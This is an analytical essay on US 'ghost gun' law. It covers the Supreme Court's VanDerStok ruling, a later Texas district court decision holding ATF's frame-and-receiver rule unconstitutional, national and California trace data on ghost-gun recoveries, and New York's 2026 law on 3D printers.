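Gorsuch thought the plaintiffs' best argument came from neighboring definitions. Congress defined a "destructive device", a category that includes bombs, to cover combinations of parts from which someone could readily assemble one, and it used similar words for silencers. The federal gun law of 1938 had covered "any part or parts" of a weapon. The plaintiffs argued that Congress therefore knew how to regulate parts, yet used no such words for ordinary guns. Gorsuch answered that this makes the weapon definition narrower than the others but doesn't show that it excludes every kit. That seems right, because a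 law can leave out loose barrels and still cover a box that holds a whole pistol.

### Why the frame was harder

The Act separately covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon", which gave the majority less text to interpret. The majority's example was an unfinished Polymer80 pistol frame, which differed from a finished one mainly in having some extra plastic tabs. According to the record, a novice could remove the tabs with common tools within minutes, then drill a few holes, also within minutes, for the pins that hold other parts in place.

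Gorsuch again relied on ordinary speech, asking what else anyone would call the object. He also made a more technical argument from the Act's marking requirement, under which manufacturers must put a serial number on the "receiver or frame" of every firearm. The Act defines "firearm" to include silencers, which have no frame in the usual sense. ATF has long treated a silencer's outer tube as its frame so that manufacturers have somewhere to put the number. Gorsuch reasoned that if "frame or receiver" covers some unfinished or unconventional objects in the marking requirement, it should be able to cover them in the definition too.

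He also pointed to ATF letters from the early 1990s and later guidance, which show that the agency had for decades treated some unfinished frames as firearms, including some no more finished than Polymer80's. At oral argument the plaintiffs' lawyer said they had no "quarrel" with that practice. This concession badly damaged their case because it meant they accepted that the Act covered some unfinished frames.

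As with kits, the Court said some objects would be too far from completion to count. It also declined to decide whether ATF may consider jigs, tools and instructions when classifying an unfinished part. That question matters a lot because, under the rule, an AR-15 blank's status can depend on whether the seller supplies a jig.

### Where the dissents are strongest

Justice Clarence Thomas would have held that the Act covers neither the kits nor the unfinished frames. His strongest argument is that Congress wrote "may readily be converted" into the definition of a weapon and used comparable language for silencers and destructive devices, but not for frames and receivers. Courts usually presume that such an omission is deliberate, but ATF's rule added the missing words.

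ATF had made the same argument in January 2021, while defending an earlier policy in a federal court in New York. It said an unfinished receiver was not a firearm merely because someone could readily convert it into a receiver.

Gorsuch replied that a frame must belong to "any such weapon", which refers back to a definition that includes weapons not yet fit for use. Thomas seems to have the stronger argument. As he pointed out, a gun can be unfinished while its frame is complete. Starter guns and disassembled rifles usually have working frames, so Congress could have included both without considering unfinished frames. His answer on silencers is also convincing. ATF stretched the word "frame" because the law required a serial number on an object with no frame, which is weak evidence of what the word means for a pistol.

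Thomas's own position has a difficulty, however, because he described ATF's older method without criticizing it. That method compared unfinished parts with finished ones and classified some unfinished frames as firearms. If Thomas accepts those results, he and the majority disagree only about how unfinished a frame may be and what evidence ATF may use. If he rejects them, a manufacturer can avoid the Act by leaving on a piece of plastic that the customer can remove in a minute.

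Thomas argued that a kit is not a weapon, because a weapon is something to fight with and a kit is a box of unfinished parts. In his view, Congress had to name starter guns because they fall outside the usual meaning of "weapon". He distinguished kits from disassembled rifles, which only need to be put back together, because someone has to cut or drill a kit's parts. Another part of the law punishes people who use a "firearm" during a violent crime, and he found it hard to imagine a criminal using an unfinished kit that way.

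That last point is weak, because the Act also defines silencers and separate receivers as firearms, as Gorsuch noted, and few people use either to commit robbery. The starter-gun objection is better, since a specially named exception is poor evidence of what "weapon" ordinarily means. But Gorsuch also used starter guns to show that Congress evidently considered less than an hour of simple work to be ready conversion, and that point doesn't depend on what counts as a weapon.

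Thomas also worried about rifles that people already own. The National Firearms Act restricts machine-gun receivers as well as complete machine guns. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit had written that anyone can convert an AR-15 to automatic fire with cheap pieces of metal. If a part counts as whatever someone can readily turn it into, every AR-15 receiver might be a machine-gun receiver, and millions of owners might be committing a felony. Gorsuch answered that the Gun Control Act and the National Firearms Act use different language for different problems, and that nothing in his reasoning let ATF regulate AR-15 receivers as machine guns. The government had also told the Court that these receivers do not qualify.

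If the Act remained ambiguous, Thomas would have applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The majority thought the Act was clear about the products in front of it.

### Eight votes on two products

Both dissenters objected to the test for a facial challenge. Thomas imagined a statute that defines a motorcycle as a motorized two-wheeler with pedals, and a regulation that adds "any motorized vehicle". The regulation is obviously wrong, but it would survive if one lawful application were enough, because it correctly covers some motorcycles. Under that test, an agency could broaden a definition almost as much as it liked, as long as the definition still included what Congress had written.

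This is a good objection to using the test in every case, and the majority did not really answer it. Gorsuch said the parties had not raised the issue and the Court would leave it for a later case. He also barred the parties from raising it when this case returned to the lower courts. Thomas reasonably concluded that courts hearing other challenges remain free to use a different test.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented on this ground alone. Courts are reluctant to strike down a whole statute because of a few bad applications, partly out of respect for elected legislators. Alito doubted that agency regulations deserve the same respect. He feared that challengers would almost always lose, since few agencies write a rule so badly that it has no lawful use. He wanted the parties to brief the question, or the Fifth Circuit to consider it first.

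But Alito also wrote that he would have joined the majority if its test were the right one, and he agreed that the Act covered the Court's two examples, a complete kit that takes 21 minutes to build and a frame that needs its tabs removed and a few holes drilled. Although the vote was seven to two, eight justices therefore accepted that ATF may regulate those products.

In separate opinions, the justices disagreed about which other products the ruling covered. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected to Alito's description of the ruling as limited to "all-but-assembled" kits and referred readers to the majority's own words. Alito replied in a footnote that the Court had not held that the Act covered any other kit or unfinished receiver. He was right about the holding, but the majority's reasoning would naturally extend to similar products from other companies.

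Sotomayor also dismissed the worry that sellers could not tell what the law required. Gun businesses had followed the Act for more than half a century, and any company in doubt could send its product to ATF for classification. She thought a company's failure to ask might suggest that it was breaking the law willfully.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote that a person acting in good faith might have substantial difficulty working out which kits and parts were firearms. He thought the word "willfully" protected such a person under most of the Act's requirements. Prosecutors can punish violations of the licensing, record-keeping or marking rules only if the person knew that the conduct was illegal. The background-check requirement has a lower standard, "knowingly", which generally means that the person knew the facts, whether or not they knew the law. A seller could therefore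 commit a crime by handing over a kit without a check, even while honestly believing that it was not a firearm.

The government had said at oral argument that it would probably not charge such a seller. Kavanaugh expected it to keep its word, but this protects sellers only as long as prosecutors continue to take that position.

In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that a court should ask whether an agency has crossed the boundaries Congress set, not whether the judges would have made the same choices within them.

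### Back before Judge O'Connor

Both sides accepted that *VanDerStok* had left the constitutional questions open. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation pursued those questions in the same case, later renamed *Defense Distributed v. Blanche*. O'Connor at first refused a preliminary injunction, and Defense Distributed appealed that refusal in March (Defense Distributed, 2026). The two organizations moved for summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, in April, according to the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF's Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026).

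O'Connor issued a 29-page opinion on August 17, 2026. Josh C reports in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional* that O'Connor found the rule's treatment of kits and unfinished parts unconstitutionally vague and a violation of the right to bear arms.

### Too vague to enforce

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have long held that this requires reasonably clear laws. People need fair notice of what is illegal, and a law should not leave officials to decide as they go along whom to punish.

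Defense Distributed had challenged the term "readily", along with the eight factors ATF uses to decide how easily someone could finish an object. It had also challenged "clearly identifiable", the point at which raw material becomes an unfinished part of a weapon. In a July brief, Defense Distributed (2025) argued too that a 1970 Fifth Circuit decision cited by ATF did not support the agency's position, because ATF conceded that the court had not considered the question.

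O'Connor accepted both arguments. Because ATF's list of factors is open-ended and has no weights or threshold, he concluded that applying it came down to "guesswork and intuition". On the phrase "clearly identifiable", he wrote that an object becomes regulated at "some unknown point" between a block of metal and a finished gun. A seller could locate that point only by learning what ATF thought.

The ruling on "readily" is open to question. Congress used the word in the Gun Control Act without listing any factors, so a seller learns more from ATF's rule, which lists eight, than from the statute alone. If the word is too vague with those factors, it is hard to see how it could be clear enough without them. The Supreme Court also had little difficulty applying it to Polymer80's kit. However, the starter gun serves as a benchmark for the Act's use of the word, and there is no such benchmark for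 turning a piece of plastic into a frame. The vagueness argument is therefore stronger against ATF's definition of a frame or receiver than against its definition of a kit.

"Clearly identifiable" is more vulnerable because ATF wrote the phrase. It probably gives enough notice to a supplier of plain metal blocks, but it gives much less guidance to a company whose casting has begun to look like a receiver.

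An appeals court might also ask whether these plaintiffs really doubted how the law applied to them. American courts have often refused to let people challenge a law as vague for others when it plainly covers their own conduct. If one of Defense Distributed's kits is as complete as Polymer80's and as quick to build, the company would struggle to claim that it could not guess how ATF would classify it. To decide this, the court would have to compare each product with the two examples in *VanDerStok*.

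### No historical tradition

The Second Amendment ruling could have wider effects, because clearer drafting would not fix the problem O'Connor identified. He applied the history-based test that the Supreme Court adopted in June 2022 in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. *The Myth of Continuity in American Gun Culture* explains that appeals courts had previously asked whether a law burdened the right to bear arms and then whether the government's reasons justified it. *Bruen* eliminated the second question. If the amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must now show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns.

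O'Connor wrote that the parties did not appear to dispute that the amendment covers people who make or repair firearms. The government therefore had to find historical laws similar to the rule, and it offered two kinds.

The government's first comparison was with laws on barrel proofing, in which an inspector test-fires a barrel to check that it will not burst. Clark (2024), in *"Proven" Safety Regulations*, makes the fullest case for such a comparison, arguing that a Massachusetts law of 1805 that set safety standards for firearms is a suitable precedent for modern gun safety laws. Dealers, including some of the leading manufacturers of the day, followed the standards and also enforced them as public officers. The government's other comparison was with early restrictions on storing gunpowder.

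O'Connor rejected both because legislators had mainly wanted to prevent accidents, whereas ATF wanted to trace privately made guns. According to CAT Outdoors, a gun-news site, he also read the old laws as safety rules for finished products, which did not limit anyone's freedom to build a gun.

The outcome depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the old laws, because *Bruen* requires a similar law, not an identical one. A serial number serves much the same purpose as proofing if proofing was meant to protect the public from dangerous guns, but not if it was meant to stop barrels from exploding. O'Connor's narrower description is closer to what the laws did. It also sets a standard that the government could hardly meet, since nobody in 1791 could trace a gun by its serial number through the records of licensed dealers.

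He also found that the rule "contradicts the actual historical tradition of personal gunsmithing". Making one's own gun, he wrote, had been common in early America and "foundational to establishing our Nation". NRA-ILA's *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era "Frame or Receiver"* (2026) reported that the opinion cites Joseph Greenlee, director of litigation at the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, for this history.

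Historians contest Greenlee's history, though his employment doesn't make it wrong. Brian DeLay's research, summarized in The Regulatory Review's *The Role of History and Tradition in Gun Control Litigation*, found that self-made firearms were rare and generally unreliable. Gunmaking was a specialized trade that relied heavily on European parts and expertise. DeLay also argues that a lack of early regulation doesn't prove that Americans were committed to unrestricted access to weapons. If few people made their own guns, legislatures had little reason to regulate the practice.

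O'Connor's approach has another difficulty. The rule leaves home gunmaking legal and puts most of its duties on businesses, so the closest historical comparison might be with laws on selling guns, not on making them.

That argument might no longer help the government much in Texas. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Deare* that the Second Amendment's text covers the sale of firearms. Jeremiah Deare had received a 97-month sentence for conspiring to deal in guns without a license and for making false statements in dealers' records. The trial judge had thought that federal licensing and record-keeping requirements did not affect the right to bear arms. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether those requirements fit the historical tradition. If they do not, the problem for ATF will be much larger than kits, because the 2022 rule extends those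 requirements to more products.

### Who can rely on the ruling

O'Connor declared section 478.11's provision on kits and section 478.12(c), on unfinished frames and receivers, unenforceable against Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members. He also issued a permanent injunction. As Josh C describes it, the injunction protects those parties in connection with four Defense Distributed products:

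- M1911 80% Frames
- the G80 Build Kit
- the Unfinished Receiver
- the Grip Module

The rule still applies to other companies and to buyers outside the foundation. Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun*, corrected reports that the judge had legalized all 3D-printed guns. However, the protected group includes future members, so a customer who wants one of the four products may be able to gain protection by joining.

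The government won on three claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make rules. According to *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case*, O'Connor found that ATF had adequately explained its change of position by citing new technology, crime data and its exemption for existing designs. He did not fault the agency for ignoring *Bruen*, which the Supreme Court decided two months after ATF published the rule. He also read *VanDerStok* as effectively confirming that Congress let ATF define "frame or receiver".

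The injunction also leaves the Gun Control Act in place. Since the Supreme Court based its ruling on the Act's text, the government might argue that a kit like Polymer80's is a firearm even without ATF's definition. The plaintiffs would presumably answer with O'Connor's Second Amendment reasoning.

### The unresolved appeal

The Trump administration's Justice Department defended the Biden-era rule in O'Connor's court, which annoyed gun-rights groups. After the ruling, Gun Owners of America urged the department not to appeal, while Everytown's legal arm said it expected an appeal. The administration was still evaluating its options on August 23, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates' trust* (2026).

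The government has 60 days from a judgment to file a notice of appeal, as CAT Outdoors' *'Relief, If Any'* noted about another gun case. O'Connor entered final judgment on August 18, so the deadline was in mid-October. It is unclear whether the department filed in time. In September, CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) reported that the president had told the department not to appeal a different ruling that loosened restrictions on what are sometimes called "gangster weapons". That makes a similar instruction in this case plausible but does not show that there was one.

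If the government did not appeal, the injunction is permanent for these parties, and other sellers would have to bring their own cases. An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which ruled against ATF in 2023 and has since decided *Deare*.

Supporters of gun control have also challenged the rule. Stempel (2026), in *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge*, reported that on August 21, four days after O'Connor's opinion, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over the rule by California and the advocacy group Giffords.

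### Flexible and fixed lines

Gorsuch and O'Connor both considered the stages between raw material and a finished gun. Gorsuch had to decide only whether some products fell inside the boundary, so he could leave it undefined. A company deciding whether to sell a new product needs to know which side of the boundary the product is on, and O'Connor held that a company could not tell this from ATF's rule.

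A fixed line would tell a manufacturer whether its product is regulated. ATF's old test for AR-15 blanks did this, and manufacturers used it to sell blanks that stopped just short of the line and to supply a jig with them. Justice Thomas's line, which would regulate only finished frames, is clearer still, but Polymer80 could avoid regulation by leaving a few plastic tabs on its frames.

A time limit would not avoid this. Suppose ATF regulated any kit that a beginner could finish within an hour. Sellers would design kits that took 70 minutes, and customers would learn from videos how to finish them in 40. ATF would also have to specify who counts as a beginner and which tools they may use, so the limit would be less certain than it looked.

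A flexible test makes this kind of design much riskier. ATF can take account of a jig, a video or a new tool without writing another rule, and a seller cannot be sure that leaving one more hole uncut will keep a part unregulated. But a seller who isn't trying to evade the law faces the same uncertainty, and might abandon a lawful product because they cannot tell how ATF will weigh the eight factors.

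Advance classification reduces the uncertainty, as Sotomayor pointed out, but it leaves the decision with ATF, which was part of O'Connor's complaint. The willfulness requirement that Kavanaugh relied on protects an honest seller from some criminal charges. It doesn't settle whether the seller must run a background check, and the standard for violating that duty is lower than willfulness.

A better-drafted rule could combine the two approaches by naming the clear cases, such as a kit with every part of a pistol or a frame that needs only tabs removed and holes drilled, and keeping a flexible test for everything else. Sellers of the most dangerous products could then hardly claim that they lacked notice, and a court that rejected the flexible test could still uphold the rule for the named cases. Better drafting would not satisfy O'Connor's reading of the Second Amendment, which requires a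 historical precedent for any restriction on homemade guns, however precise.

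## What happened to ghost-gun recoveries after the rule

ATF's rule has been in force, with some interruptions, since August 24, 2022. If controlling kits and unfinished parts works, police should eventually find fewer ghost guns. Police in California found fewer within months, but in New York City the numbers fell only in 2025. The national count stopped growing in 2023, the last year for which ATF seems to have published one, so the national evidence covers only one full year under the rule.

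### The national count

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, a chapter of its January 2025 gun trafficking assessment, gives the number of suspected ghost guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing each year. The yearly totals include conversion devices, small parts that make a semiautomatic gun fire automatically, because federal law treats each one as a machine gun even when it isn't installed. The last column below excludes them.

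| Year | Ghost guns submitted | Change on previous year | Conversion devices | Total without devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 2,648 | +63% | – | – |
| 2019 | 5,926 | +124% | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | +44% | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | +127% | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | +41% | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | +1% | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Total recoveries grew by about 85 percent a year from 2017 to 2021 and by about 19 percent a year from 2021 to 2023. Nearly all of the growth in the second period came in 2022, when the rule applied for only the last four months, and the total barely rose in 2023. The Trace (2025), a news outlet that covers gun violence, noted that the 2023 increase was by far the smallest on record and suggested that the rule might be having an effect.

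The figures look better for the rule when conversion devices are excluded, with recoveries falling 11 percent in 2023. This is also a fairer test because the rule was aimed at kits and unfinished parts. But ATF's tables give different counts of the devices. The yearly figures add up to 8,740 for 2022 and 2023, while a breakdown by type lists only 6,296 in a category that also includes machine guns and their parts. If the lower number is right and the devices are split between the two years in the same proportion, the fall was about 7 percent.

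Everytown's *The Supreme Court Upholds Life-Saving Ghost Gun Rule in Bondi v. VanDerStok* claims that the rule has reduced ghost-gun recoveries nationwide. ATF's figures show a reduction only if conversion devices are excluded, and they do not show its cause. By ATF's overall totals, ghost guns rose from 4.2 percent of all guns submitted for tracing in 2021 to 5.2 percent in 2022 and 5.3 percent in 2023.

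There is little evidence for later years. In June 2026, ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) still used the 2023 count. ATF has since released general tracing data through 2025, but its tables are of little use here. For example, the 2024 page for the District of Columbia in ATF's *Firearms Trace Data* lists 28 conversion devices but has no line for ghost guns.

Asher (2026), in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, found that total traces had fallen slightly for two years in a row and that the share ATF successfully traced had passed 80 percent for the first time. A drop in ghost guns would help raise that share, because ATF can rarely trace them, but so would better record-keeping by dealers.

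### What a trace count measures

The count covers only guns that police found, recognized as homemade and reported to ATF. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and ATF thinks they recover many more ghost guns than they report.

Ghost guns can be hard for police to recognize. Many kit pistols look like Glocks, and some contain parts bearing a commercial manufacturer's name. California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024) adds that some have fake serial numbers, and that police probably mistook others for factory guns with filed-off serial numbers. ATF has been training officers to identify ghost guns, so recorded recoveries would have risen somewhat even if the number of ghost guns had stayed the same.

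This could bias the comparison either way. If police were still learning in 2023, the flat total hides a real fall. If most agencies had already learned by 2022, the growth due to learning would have ended around then, causing a slowdown even without the rule.

New laws can also push the count up, because making it a crime to have an unmarked gun gives police a new reason to seize one. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* estimated that ghost guns had reached about 20 percent of the crime guns recovered in the state by 2021, but cautioned that some of the growth might reflect enforcement of a 2019 law requiring owners to get serial numbers for homemade guns.

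ATF's methods have also changed, and in January 2026 it warned that the parameters of its data varied between volumes of the trafficking assessment. The 2022 rule cited roughly 45,240 suspected ghost guns from 2016 through 2021, but the newer series has 37,980 from 2017 through 2021. The extra year, 2016, can hardly explain a gap of more than 7,000, since police submitted only 1,629 in all of 2017.

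A traced ghost gun was not necessarily used in a shooting. The two most common reasons for tracing one in 2022 and 2023 were that the gun was "under investigation" or that someone possessed it illegally, and together they made up nearly half the total. From 2017 through 2023, ATF associated its 92,702 traces with about 1,692 homicides and attempted homicides and 4,106 other violent crimes.

### California and the cities

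California has better data than the federal government because state law requires local police to report every crime gun they recover. They reported three ghost guns in 2013, 1,572 in 2019 and 10,877 in 2021. The number fell to 10,098 in 2022 and 8,340 in 2023. By 2025 it was 37 percent below its 2021 level, according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California’s Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026). That is still about four times the 2019 figure.

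However, California had its own, considerably broader law, most of which took effect on June 30, 2022, eight weeks before the federal rule. The largest quarterly drop in recoveries came between the third and fourth quarters of that year, too close to both dates for the timing alone to favor either explanation. Until ATF issued its open letter on unfinished pistol frames at the end of December, some sellers took the federal rule to leave frames sold alone unregulated, so the state law probably explains more of the first drop.

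A state enforcement program provides a small check on whether ghost-gun recoveries fell because police were looking less hard. Its agents visit people who acquired guns legally and later lost the right to have them. KPBS's *California AG* (2023) reported that the agents seized 39 ghost guns in 2021 and 54 in 2022. They seized 39 in 2024, according to CSLEA (2025), a union for state law-enforcement staff, and only 10 in 2025, according to the California Department of Justice. The agents made slightly more visits in 2025 than in 2024, so less effort doesn't explain the fall. But the numbers are very small, and the people visited are unusual because they could once buy a gun legally.

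Elsewhere in the state, Everytown cites Los Angeles police statistics for 2024 that show a 50 percent fall since 2022. San Diego County recovered 207 ghost guns in 2022, 210 in 2023 and 129 in 2024, as the Times of San Diego (2025) reported. (The county described this as a continuing downward trend, which is a generous reading of 207 followed by 210.)

New York City had a much later peak. Police there seized 10 ghost guns in all of 2020. By August 10 of each year, they had seized 304 in 2024, 168 in 2025 and 199 in 2026 (Kriegstein, 2026, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*). Police were therefore finding large numbers two years after the federal rule took effect. A department spokesperson credited the later decline to enforcement, lawsuits against manufacturers and retailers, and laws passed in 2022 and 2025 that restricted shipments into the city.

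The trend may even be upward in some places. Federal agents warned of growing numbers in the Atlanta area in September 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *Federal agents warn of growing number of ghost guns in metro Atlanta* (2026). A warning is weaker evidence than a yearly count, but Georgia is not on ATF's list of 17 states with ghost-gun laws. If the federal rule were enough by itself, one would hope to see it working there.

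ATF combines the years for Maryland, where Baltimore had a serious ghost-gun problem. Police in the state submitted 1,936 ghost guns from 2017 through 2021 and 3,006 in 2022 and 2023. The rule took effect nearly eight months into the second period, so these totals cannot show whether the number had begun to fall.

### What happened to the sellers

Polymer80, for years the largest seller in this market, faced lawsuits from cities as well as the new federal rule. In May 2023 the company and its founders agreed to pay $5 million to settle Los Angeles's lawsuit, and the company agreed to stop selling kits in California without serial numbers and background checks. It settled with Baltimore in February 2024 and closed later that year.

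The lawsuits mattered partly because the rule was not fully in force. In March 2023 Judge O'Connor barred ATF from enforcing it against Polymer80 while the company's challenge continued, and other sellers won similar orders. He vacated the whole rule that summer, but in August the Supreme Court allowed ATF to keep enforcing it during the appeal. A court order therefore protected the most important seller from the rule for part of 2023, the only full year in the national figures. The rule might have achieved more if it had applied to everyone, but city attorneys may have been responsible for some of its apparent effect.

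Polymer80's size made this possible. A company with a known address, a national market and money to lose is easy to sue, and when it closes, its customers have to find another supplier. California's reports describe a single seller that shipped more than 200,000 kits into the state between 2017 and 2023, which made it an excellent chokepoint. Someone who prints frames in a basement and sells a few to acquaintances is a much harder target.

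Closing a seller does not remove the kits it has already sold. California police recovered 37,064 ghost guns from 2018 through 2023. Even if all of them had come from that seller, more than 80 percent of its kits would still be unaccounted for. Some buyers presumably never finished their kits, and many of the finished guns will never be used in a crime, but police could keep finding the rest for decades. That makes the quick fall in California more surprising, and it means a slow fall elsewhere would not show that the rule had failed.

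### What peer-reviewed studies have tested

A good test of the rule would compare ghost-gun recoveries in similar places with and without their own ghost-gun laws, starting well before 2022, and check whether they diverged when each restriction took effect. The most relevant peer-reviewed evidence is weaker than such a test would provide.

*Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey of a national sample of adults. Of the 12,909 respondents, 4,059 owned a working gun and 138 owned at least one that a licensed manufacturer had not made. The paper estimates that 2.9 million adults owned about 10.1 million such guns. About half of these guns had serial numbers, so the survey covers more than ghost guns.

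Of the owners who had last acquired a homemade gun within the previous two years, and so after the rule, 67 percent had gone through a background check for that gun, compared with 45 percent of those whose last acquisition was older. For serial numbers, the figures were 69 and 54 percent.

Both differences are in the direction ATF intended, but the recent group had only 40 people and the older one had 91. The difference in background checks was narrowly significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.046), and the difference in serial numbers was not significant (p = 0.14). The survey had no comparison group that the rule left unaffected, and the researchers considered the sample too small to analyze the rule's effect directly. The results also depend on people's memories and candor, and someone who built a pistol to avoid a background check may not want to tell a survey company about it.

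De Biasi, Braga and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost guns and crime*, compared the ghost guns that police recovered in two California cities, and the crimes connected with them, to find out whether patterns differed by city or reflected general trends. The comparison is useful for local police, but it cannot show the effect of the state law or the federal rule, because both apply in both cities.

### Printed guns and conversion devices

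The national figures do not separate printed guns from other ghost guns, so nobody can use them to calculate how far printing has replaced kits. ATF says only that police are encountering printed guns more often.

The survey by Fletcher and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common printed guns are among owners. They made up 16 percent of the homemade guns in the survey, compared with 34 percent from kits and 32 percent from unfinished frames or receivers. These figures cover all the homemade guns people owned at the end of 2024, including those made long before the rule, so the printed share among recent crime guns could be much higher or lower.

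Police in New York say that printed guns are still increasing while the overall number of ghost guns is below its 2024 level, as one would expect if printing were replacing kits. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention reports that companies are moving from unfinished parts to products for use with printers and milling machines. California, New York and other states have responded with laws on printers and gun parts.

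But printing was spreading before the rule. In November 2021 investigators searched the Wisconsin home of a man with a felony conviction who was trading homemade guns for methamphetamine. They found several 3D printers in the basement, along with printed frames, conversion devices and a plastic .22-caliber pistol that did not set off a certified metal detector. A man arrested in Ohio the following March said he had been making guns since 2020. Printers have also become cheaper and better, so some of the increase would have happened even if kits had remained easy to buy.

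Conversion devices are a weaker example of substitution, although their numbers have risen faster. The count rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023, doubling in 2023 alone. Unlike a kit, a conversion device does not let someone who cannot get a gun make one. It attaches to a working semiautomatic gun, which can be an ordinary factory-made pistol, so a person might want one whether or not they want a kit. The devices were also becoming more common before ATF restricted kits.

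Yearly totals for conversion devices are erratic, too. The count fell to 148 in 2020 before rising again. North Dakota, one of the least populous states, accounted for 980 of the 11,088 devices traced from 2019 through 2023, more than Pennsylvania and Michigan combined. One or two very large seizures probably explain that. Training has also increased the count, because an officer who has never seen a conversion device can easily overlook a coin-sized piece of plastic.

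### How much the rule explains

Gun violence fell in much of the country during these years, which by itself would lead police to recover fewer guns of every kind. California's firearm homicide rate dropped by 35 percent in three years. In San Diego County, gun injuries and killings both fell from 2022 to 2025 (Dyer, 2026, *New report finds ‘significant’ drop in San Diego gun violence*). New York City officials announced record-low shootings in 2026.

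The best evidence that falling crime doesn't fully explain the decline in ghost-gun recoveries comes from California. Between 2021 and 2025, recoveries of ghost guns there fell by 37 percent, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers fell by only 2 percent. A general decline in crime should have reduced both.

This comparison is imperfect because nearly all ghost guns are fairly new, while police still recover factory-made guns that are decades old. Asher notes that Americans have bought fewer guns each year since 2020. He also found that recently purchased guns made up an unusually large share of those ATF traced from 2020 through 2022, and a smaller share afterward. If pandemic demand for new guns faded, ghost-gun recoveries would have fallen faster than recoveries of other guns even without a change in the law. A better comparison would be with factory-made guns sold in the year or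 two before police recovered them.

The same figures are evidence that criminals did not all switch to ordinary guns. If they had, California police should have recovered about 4,000 more serialized guns a year by 2025, but recoveries of those guns fell by 2 percent. Some criminals may still have switched, since gun violence fell so much that one might have expected a larger drop.

California's own law is harder to rule out, since the state supplied 39 percent of the ghost guns that ATF counted in 2022 and 2023. ATF does not give California's total for each year. If that total fell by 17 percent between those years, as the state's own count did, California would account for at least three-quarters of the national fall in ghost guns other than conversion devices. The number of these guns in the rest of the country would have fallen by 5 percent or risen by 1 percent, depending on which of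 ATF's counts of conversion devices is right.

Outside California, even a flat year was a sharp break from the earlier growth. Police there submitted an average of 3,421 ghost guns a year from 2017 through 2021 and, on the same assumption, more than 15,000 in 2022. Most of those states had no ghost-gun law of their own, so the federal rule probably helped stop the growth. But these figures don't separate its effect from those of the lawsuits, the fading demand for new guns and the end of the period when police were learning what to look for. They also give no basis for crediting the rule with the fall in shootings.

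Better data may be coming. In August 2024, ATF changed its tracing system so that police could report printed guns and conversion devices more easily. If ATF publishes those counts by year and state, researchers will be able to compare Georgia with California and see whether printed guns are replacing kits.

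## State laws on 3D printers, barrels and convertible pistols

The 2022 federal rule has little effect on people who print frames at home, because they never buy a kit or an unfinished part. Everytown's *Printing Violence* argues that printing has accelerated as kits have become harder to get. The national tracing data cannot confirm this, but state legislators have acted on the same belief. New York and California have passed laws meant to block 3D printers from printing guns. California has also restricted barrels, which are hard to print, and both states have restricted factory-made pistols that accept conversion devices.

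### New York's printer law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on May 27, 2026. It was part of a budget bill that also dealt with drones, lobbying fees and car insurance, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026).

Under the law, making a major gun component without a license is now a class D felony (City & State New York, 2026). Sharing gun files can be a misdemeanor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, noted that the original bill made sharing a felony, and that legislators added an exception for senders who reasonably believe the recipient will not print the parts illegally. It is unclear whether the exception also covers someone who has the files and intends to share them but has not yet done so. Legislators also dropped a requirement that stores sell every printer and computer-controlled mill face to face.

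The other part regulates the machines. The statute, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines "three-dimensional printer" to include any machine that builds an object from a digital design file or follows such a file to cut material away. The definition therefore covers computer-controlled mills, including the Ghost Gunner and the mills in ordinary machine shops.

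Each new machine will need "blocking technology", which must hold every job until software has checked that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal part. The illegal parts are unfinished frames and receivers, major components, and parts for converting a semiautomatic gun to automatic fire.

The legislature left open how accurate the software must be. Three state bodies have 90 days to convene a working group of experts, which then has a year to recommend minimum standards. The Division of Criminal Justice Services then has nine months to issue rules, and the ban on selling or delivering machines without blocking technology starts a year after that. If every step takes the full time allowed, the ban would start around the middle of 2029. But if the working group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, there will be no rules or ban until it finds otherwise. EFF hopes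 for that outcome, but complains that the group has no duty to inform the public about its work.

The division may also build a library of gun blueprints, including scans of guns police have seized, and share it with printer companies and software developers. It must guard the library against misuse, since a complete, well-organized collection of gun files would help the people the law is meant to stop.

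Enforcement is mostly through civil courts. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can seek a court order against a seller, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A penalty of $5,000 per product also applies, but only to a "gun industry member", a term from another New York statute on firearms businesses. An ordinary printer company could argue that the term does not cover it.

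### California waits for a standard

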